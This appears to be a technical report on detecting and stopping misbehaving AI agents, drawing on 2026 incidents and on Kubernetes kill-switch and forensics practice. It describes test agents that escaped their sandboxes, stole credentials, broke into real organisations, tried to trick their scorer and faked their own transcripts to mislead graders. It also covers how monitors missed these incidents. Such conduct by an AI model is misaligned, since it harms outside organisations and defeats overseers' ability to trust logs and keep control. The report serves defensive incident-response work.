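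Hugging Face ran language-model agents over more than 17,000 events to build the timeline, list the credentials that the misbehaving agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company.

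Without the logs from the outside machine, Hugging Face would have had only its own records, which could not include the agents' preparations elsewhere. Other victims may not have such logs. The figure of 17,600 counts only recovered actions, so the true total may be higher.

The logs did not show who was running the agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model the system used. OpenAI could have identified the model, but did not yet know that its agents were involved.

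### When OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings for weeks. Most concerned an internal service from which agents could install software packages. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another there and using it to reach places outside their test environments.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages |
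| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
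| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The most instructive is the June alert, which came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders correctly identified the test that had caused it, but staff then misjudged whether the activity was acceptable. The scan may have looked like part of the task, since an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack its targets.

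The alert on 19 July came while agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger it. OpenAI describes the activity on its own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its own investigation had identified them as stolen. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked for the credentials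 to be revoked. This was about nine days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems and a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI improved its searches with hindsight, and the report doesn't give a false positive rate for the new monitoring. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had made a better decision than the staff on call in June.

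### What the transcripts added

In these tests, the saved transcript of each agent's session included the model's reasoning as well as its tool calls, so OpenAI had evidence of motive that Hugging Face's platform logs lacked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 of these transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

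METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Hugging Face had instead inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

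METR accepted no payment for the work, but OpenAI gave it free use of OpenAI's models and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so its findings do not independently verify the dates in OpenAI's report.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems.

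The test machines were supposed to be offline, and the prompt told Claude that they were. But the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The six runs affected three organisations.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | How that part of the activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | The model continued after recognising that the target was real |
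| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | PyPI, the public library of Python packages, automatically removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

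Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, the second day of the review, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the activity had gone unrecognised for 12 to 16 weeks.

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, which was the quickest detection in these cases, but the removal did not lead to the agent. The agent continued with credentials it had already taken from one of the computers that ran the package. Anthropic learned of the package only when it read the transcript weeks or months later.

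Anthropic already had transcripts in which the models discussed whether their targets were real, whereas the Hugging Face investigation depended on obtaining logs from another company's system. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, so a monitor reading that reasoning during the run could have raised an alert. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped, as would a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs.

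In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for Sophos, McKerchar credits Anthropic with finding and disclosing the incidents itself but adds that the timeline "leaves room for improvement". In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. If that incident happened before the July review, the review either missed it or did not cover it.

### Searching old transcripts

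A search like Anthropic's can uncover behaviour that raised no alert at the time. The investigator chooses a set of past sessions, filters them for signs of the behaviour, and reads those that remain. Anthropic doesn't describe its filter in detail. METR's main set came from a simple text search by OpenAI for transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the location of the agents' message board and the prefix the agents put on their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, which METR combined with an overlapping set of about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion.

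People can accept more false positives from a one-off search than from a permanent alert. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, reviewers would have to read 141 harmless transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is about 24 hours of work, which a small team could finish in a day. Reading ten times as many might be worthwhile after a serious incident, but not every week.

The method would also work for the payment example. If the company found an attacker's instructions in a three-month-old payment log, the security team could search saved agent sessions for the outside address in those instructions. If Dana's session contained the address, the team could check the audit log and network records from the same time to see whether the password had left the company.

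The search can find only what the investigator thinks to look for. Agents in the OpenAI incident also exchanged files through outside services, and a search for the message board would have missed any agent that used only those services. In the payment example, a search for the attacker's address would fail if the planted text had encoded it. Investigators can also miss incidents by choosing the wrong sessions to search. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it would have missed any incidents in runs it wrongly excluded.

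METR tested the coverage of its set by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this, it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, and some appeared to end early, so the transcripts together contained a little over 90% of the activity. They also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI supplied exact times.

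Some transcripts were also false in places. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they experimented with making one command appear in the record while another ran. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful examples, all small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two organizations may be describing different copies of the record. METR found no agent that had used the technique to hide a larger action, but acknowledges that successful enough tampering might leave no sign in a transcript. Investigators should therefore check important tool calls against a record the agent can't change, such as system calls that a monitor sends to a separate machine.

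Another weakness is that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read METR's transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had presented some findings misleadingly.

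An investigator can estimate how many incidents a search misses by adding transcripts of staged incidents to the ones being searched. If the search finds 8 of 10 staged cases and 6 real ones, the true number of real cases may be nearer to 6/0.8, or 7.5. The estimate is reliable only if the staged cases are about as hard to find as the real ones. An organisation can search only the transcripts it has kept, and it has none for an agent that somebody else runs.

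### Agents from inside and outside the organisation

An outside organisation may wait weeks to hear about an agent's activity. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after finding out. Anthropic, by comparison, took three days to notify the organisations its models had entered. The Medicare dates don't show which record led OpenAI to the access, or whether the Australian government had noticed anything itself.

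An organisation harmed by an agent it runs can have both evidence of the damage and the agent's records, but this doesn't guarantee quick detection. PocketOS lost a database that its customers were using, which is hard to overlook. The agents that attacked OpenAI's package service took administrator access for a second time on 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came six days later.

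When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation and the company running the agent each hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face had signs of an intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. Anthropic had complete records of several break-ins but received no complaint that would have prompted it to read them. The table therefore gives separate delays for the affected organisation and the company running the agent. Where a source dates an event only to the day or month, the table gives the delay as a range or an upper limit.

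| Where the agent came from | Incident | Delay measured from | Affected organisation noticed | Company running the agent recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected organisation | PocketOS database | Deletion in April | Within about a day | Same organisation |
| The affected organisation | OpenAI's package service, first compromise | Administrator access on 26 June | Within 28 hours, but let the test continue | Same organisation |
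| The affected organisation | OpenAI's package service, second compromise | Administrator access on 13 July | 6 days | Same organisation |
| Outside | Hugging Face | First data taken from production on 11 July | About 2 days | About 9 days |
| Outside | Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Earliest incidents, in April | Two had not noticed by 27 July; Anthropic had not reached the third by 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
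| Outside | Medicare portal | Access on 18 June | OpenAI informed the government after 12 weeks | 6 to 11 weeks |

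## Stopping an agent after an alert

An alert limits damage only if someone stops the agent before its next harmful action. The delay includes the time it takes for the alert to appear, for a person to decide what to do, and for the stop to take effect. If a rule searches the logs every five minutes, an analyst needs five minutes to decide, and revoking the agent's access takes one minute, the stop comes an average of 2.5 + 5 + 1 = 8.5 minutes after the action. That is far too late for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but it could interrupt a slower attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took hours to spread.

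Incident plans written for human attackers can be even slower. *Kubernetes incident response*, a checklist from the cloud security company Wiz, schedules blocking the affected namespace's network traffic in the first 15 minutes but replacing stolen service account tokens only after 30 to 45 minutes. An agent running one command every two seconds, the pace of one that Sysdig's researchers recorded, could run 900 commands in half an hour.

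| Action | Time to intervene once it starts | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database or its backups | Seconds at most | Refuse it, or ask a person first |
| Printing a password or sending data out | None, once the output has left | Refuse it, or ask a person first |
| Restarting an application again and again | Minutes | A limit on repeats, and an alert |
| Listing pods, reading logs, mapping the network | Minutes to days | An alert |

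### Checks before an action

Narasimha sorts an agent's tools by the harm they can do and sets a different check for each environment.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | A person approves first |
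| Delete | A person approves first | A person approves first | Refused |

The payment command doesn't fit this table well. A team might class it as a read because it changes nothing, but nobody can remove the password once it is in the prompt. Narasimha handles this separately, by leaving `pods/exec` out of agents' roles and keeping credentials in tool servers that never return them to the agent. A team that adopts only the table should move any read that can expose a secret into the row for changes.

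In Narasimha's design, the gateway holds a call that needs approval and shows the reviewer who requested it, why, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. The approval expires, and it is tied to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name and arguments, so if Dana approves `df -h` in the payment pod, the agent can't use her approval to run `env`. NVIDIA likewise considers it inadequate to approve a risky action once and then let the agent repeat it.

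A hash covers only the text of a call, not everything the call sets off. If Dana approves `sh fix.sh` and the agent then edits `fix.sh`, the hash still matches. Prempti's guardrails mode has a similar gap. NVIDIA therefore recommends limits enforced by the operating system, including company-wide bans that a user's approval can't override.

For repeated actions, Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the agent and hands the incident to a person. It triggers after several failed repairs of the same object, several refusals, or a change that doesn't reduce the fault the agent was trying to fix.

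### The emergency stop

Narasimha also describes a "kill switch" for an agent that runs in its own pod and reaches everything else through a gateway. The switch combines four steps in one action, which the team should rehearse.

The first step is to revoke the agent's service account and cloud identity. According to its *Managing Service Accounts* documentation, Kubernetes has no specific mechanism to cancel a short-lived token, which lasts an hour by default. An administrator can delete the service account, after which the API server rejects its tokens within about a minute. Removing the account's role bindings also works, because the API server checks permissions on every new request. But a service that verifies tokens without calling the API server will accept the agent's token until it expires.

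Cloud credentials can last longer. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a range of 15 minutes to 36 hours. AWS checks permissions each time someone uses a credential, so a policy that denies everything will stop the agent before its credentials expire, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect. Denying a whole role also cuts off everyone else who uses it, but an administrator can deny a single session if the company gave the agent's sessions a recognisable name. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes another method, which rejects credentials issued before a chosen time. An agent that can still request credentials would get new ones, so the team also has to remove the link between the service account and the cloud role.

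Revoking an agent's access probably won't close a shell that is already open, because the API server checks permission when the session starts. *Kubectl Exec Times Out After 4 Hours*, a support note from the cluster management company Platform9, describes idle sessions that stayed open for four hours because nobody had set a shorter limit.

The second step, scaling the agent to zero, tells Kubernetes to shut down all of the agent's pods. It doesn't stop programs that the agent started elsewhere. A developer reported on GitHub that a process started in a pod through exec kept running after the connection was closed. A scheduled job that the agent created will also continue if it runs under a different service account. Software that keeps the cluster matched to a repository may start the agent again, so a team that uses it should change the repository too.

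The third step isolates the agent's network with a policy that allows no traffic. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several ways this can fall short:

- Policies are additive, so a policy that allows nothing has no effect on traffic that another policy allows. The team has to remove the other policy or change the pod's labels so that it no longer applies.
- The cluster's network software determines whether a new policy closes existing connections.
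- The Kubernetes API offers no way to tell when a policy has taken effect.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node. Pods that share the node's network often escape the policy altogether.

Once the agent is scaled to zero, this step affects only those of its own pods that are slow to shut down or that start again. The team may need it more for the pods the agent entered.

The last step is to end the agent's sessions at the gateway. This matters if the gateway verifies tokens without contacting the API server, or accepts an existing session without checking the token again. A request the gateway has already forwarded may still finish, because the tool server runs it with its own credentials.

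Narasimha argues that revoking the agent's identity and gateway access is enough to stop it, even if its pod keeps running. This is convincing where the agent has no other means of access, but it doesn't undo or halt what the agent has already started. It also fails if the agent has a second credential, such as the token the PocketOS agent found. Freezing the agent's process before revoking anything would be safer. The paper reports no test of the emergency stop, and none of its proposed experiments would measure how long one takes.

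### The payment pod, minute by minute

Suppose the agent in the payment example runs in its own pod under the login `payments-debugger`, and its role allows exec. An attacker has hijacked it through a planted log line. After printing the password, the agent starts a background program in `payments-api` that sends payment records to an outside address. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event or response | What remains |
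|---|---|---|
| 14:03:11 | The agent prints the environment variables | The password is in the prompt |
| 14:03:45 | The agent starts the background program | The program no longer needs the agent |
| 14:06 | A scheduled search raises an alert | Everything above |
| 14:08 | An analyst sees the outside address, pauses the agent's container and removes its role bindings | The background program and the agent's cloud credentials |
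| 14:10 | The team relabels the `payments-api` pod so that Kubernetes starts a replacement, then blocks and pauses the old one | The stolen password still works |
| 14:12 | The team denies the agent's cloud session and ends its gateway sessions | Any jobs the agent scheduled |
| 14:14 | The team replaces the database password and restarts the pods that use it | Payments may fail briefly |
| 14:15 to 14:30 | The team saves evidence, then deletes both old pods | Copies of the stolen records |
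| 14:35 | The team searches the audit log for anything else the login created | |

The background program ran for more than six minutes, even though the response was quick. Pausing its container at 14:10 stopped it, whether or not the network policy had closed its connection. If the analyst had stopped only the agent, the program would have kept sending records.

If the agent runs on Dana's laptop under her login, there is no agent pod to pause. The team would use its EDR product to stop `claude` and the programs it started, or to cut the laptop off from the network. Revoking Dana's login as well would lock her out during an outage.

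### Evidence to save before deleting the pod

Scaling the agent to zero early, as in Narasimha's order of steps, can destroy the best record of why the agent acted, which is the harness's session file. If the harness keeps that file inside the pod, it is deleted with the pod.

| Evidence | Where it is | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The agent's pod or the developer's laptop | When someone deletes the pod or clears the files |
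| Running processes, open connections and memory | The node that runs `payments-api` | When the container stops |
| Files changed inside the container | The same node | When Kubernetes removes the container |
| Kubernetes events about the pod | The cluster | After one hour by default |
| Audit events, Falco alerts and gateway decisions | Central log storage | When the company's retention period ends |

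AWS's *Incident response and forensics* lists steps for responding to a compromised pod. The team isolates the pod, revokes its cloud credentials and stops Kubernetes from placing new pods on the node. It labels the pod as under investigation so that other administrators leave it alone. It then copies the node's memory, lists processes and connections, saves the container's logs and state, pauses the container and takes a snapshot of the disk. The team replaces the pod only after these steps.

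A post on AWS's security blog instead puts collecting evidence before isolation. Collecting first preserves live connections, but it also lets a theft continue. In the payment example, records are leaving the company, so the team should isolate first and accept losing the live connections. If the agent had only printed the password, the team could collect first.

Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* adds that an attacker who notices the investigation may delete data. It says that deleting the workload immediately makes sense when stopping the attack matters more than uptime or preserving evidence. Whichever order the team chooses, it should restrict access to the saved memory and transcript, which contain the database password.

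### Removing pods that someone has entered

Box, a file-storage company, automated part of this clean-up in 2021 with a program named `kube-exec-controller`, which its engineers describe in Kubernetes' *Using Admission Controllers to Detect Container Drift at Runtime*. They were concerned that a developer could use `kubectl exec` to alter a running container without code review, and that the altered container could then serve customers for a long time.

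The Kubernetes API server notifies Box's *kube-exec-controller* of every `exec` and `attach` request. The controller always permits the request, then labels the pod with the user's name and the time. When a timer runs out, the controller sends Kubernetes a request to evict the pod, which shuts it down, and normally a fresh copy replaces it. Kubernetes delays the eviction if it would leave fewer copies of the application running than its owners require. The timer is 600 seconds by default, according to the project's page, and developers can extend it if they need longer to debug.

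With that default, the controller would evict the payment pod at 14:13:11. This would end the background program even if nobody read the alert. It wouldn't protect the password, and it would destroy evidence unless the team extended the timer. An agent with a developer's login might extend the timer too. The controller also evicts pods after harmless commands, such as reading a log, and it can't detect what someone types inside an open shell.

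The project appears to be dormant, although a copy of its page from April 2026 has no notice that Box has archived it. Ecosyste.ms' *kube-exec-controller*, a catalogue entry from June 2024, dates the last code change to 2 December 2021. An October 2025 entry from Ecosyste.ms lists no release since 2021. A team could still reuse the idea, but it should expect to test and maintain the code itself. In Box's example configuration, the API server rejects exec requests whenever it can't reach the controller, so a fault in unmaintained code could keep engineers out of pods during an outage.

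### Narrower access and clearer alerts

HelixML, which sells software for running AI agents, changed its agents' access after an accident. Its article *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes how the author gave Claude Code `kubectl` access to the production cluster while waiting for his flight to take off. By the time the plane's internet connection worked, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. He spent half the flight rebuilding it, with colleagues sending him passwords and keys over WhatsApp. He doesn't say what he had asked the agent to do or which command caused the deletion.

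HelixML's agent now has access to a repository of the cluster's configuration files instead of the cluster itself. The agent proposes an edit in a pull request, a person reviews and merges it, and a program named Flux applies it. In the first case, an alert at 4 a.m. predicted that a storage volume would fill up within four days. The agent proposed a one-line change to enlarge the volume from 8 to 20 gibibytes. After the author merged it, usage fell from 91.5% to 37%. This is one easy repair, reported by a company that sells the agent software.

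A Kubernetes role can allow `patch` and leave out `delete`, so it overstates the problem to say that `kubectl` offers no boundary between resizing a volume and deleting a namespace. But a permitted `patch` can still shut down an application, so review adds protection that a narrower role doesn't.

The move also makes detection easier. If an agent's identity has no reason to change the cluster directly, the team can alert on any attempt, without needing a baseline or having to judge whether the task justified it. The rule would match `create`, `update`, `patch` and `delete` requests from that identity, including refused ones. It must also match requests to `pods/exec` explicitly, because their verb can be `get`. False alerts should come mainly from configuration mistakes and emergency work.

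This rule has no effect if the agent can access an engineer's login. It also misses a harmful change that a reviewer has merged, because the cluster's audit log attributes that change to Flux. The investigator would have to check the repository's history, which should show the agent's proposal, the reviewer and the exact edit.

Review slows repairs. HelixML acknowledges that it doesn't help when a volume will fill up in 20 minutes, and that the method is poorly suited to live debugging, where an engineer needs to read logs and inspect pods. Dana's original task was this kind of work. A company therefore needs emergency access, such as a 30-minute login tied to an open incident. The alert on direct changes should stay on while that access is in use so an analyst can compare each change with the incident.

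Review also becomes less useful when people do it too often. HelixML's author says a one-line change takes ten seconds to review, and he plans to merge volume resizes automatically once the agent has handled 50 correctly. An agent that succeeds 50 times in a row could still plausibly have an error rate of up to about 6%. The plan is still reasonable, because it would cover only one setting. Reserving approval for riskier changes might also keep reviewers attentive, which matters because Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands.

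### Automatic shutdown or human confirmation

An automatic stop is faster than a person, but it also acts on false alarms. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are real, *H* the harm that waiting for a person would allow, and *F* the harm of stopping a harmless agent. Stopping automatically is better when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

At the example company, a 1% false positive rate meant 9 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so an automatic stop would make sense only if *H* were more than 111 times *F*. At a rate of 0.01%, with 9 real alerts and 10 false ones, *H* would need to be only slightly larger than *F*.

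*F* can be large when the agent is halfway through a repair. Suppose Dana's agent is replacing the database password with her permission. It has changed the password in the database but not yet in the Secret that the payment service reads. If an automatic rule stops the agent there, the service can't open new connections to the database, so the false alarm causes an outage. Whoever takes over has to work out from the transcript which steps are complete.

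Some ways of stopping an agent can do less harm than others. Pausing it between tool calls lets the current command finish, keeps its memory as evidence, and allows it to resume if the alert was false, while deleting its pod does none of these. A team could therefore pause agents automatically on a few precise signals, such as a direct change by an agent that should only open pull requests, and require a person to approve revoking shared logins or shutting down a service.

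Pausing the agent can still leave the payment service broken, so the alert should page someone who can finish the repair as well as someone who can judge the agent's behavior. Human reviewers can also be wrong, as when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test that triggered the June alert.
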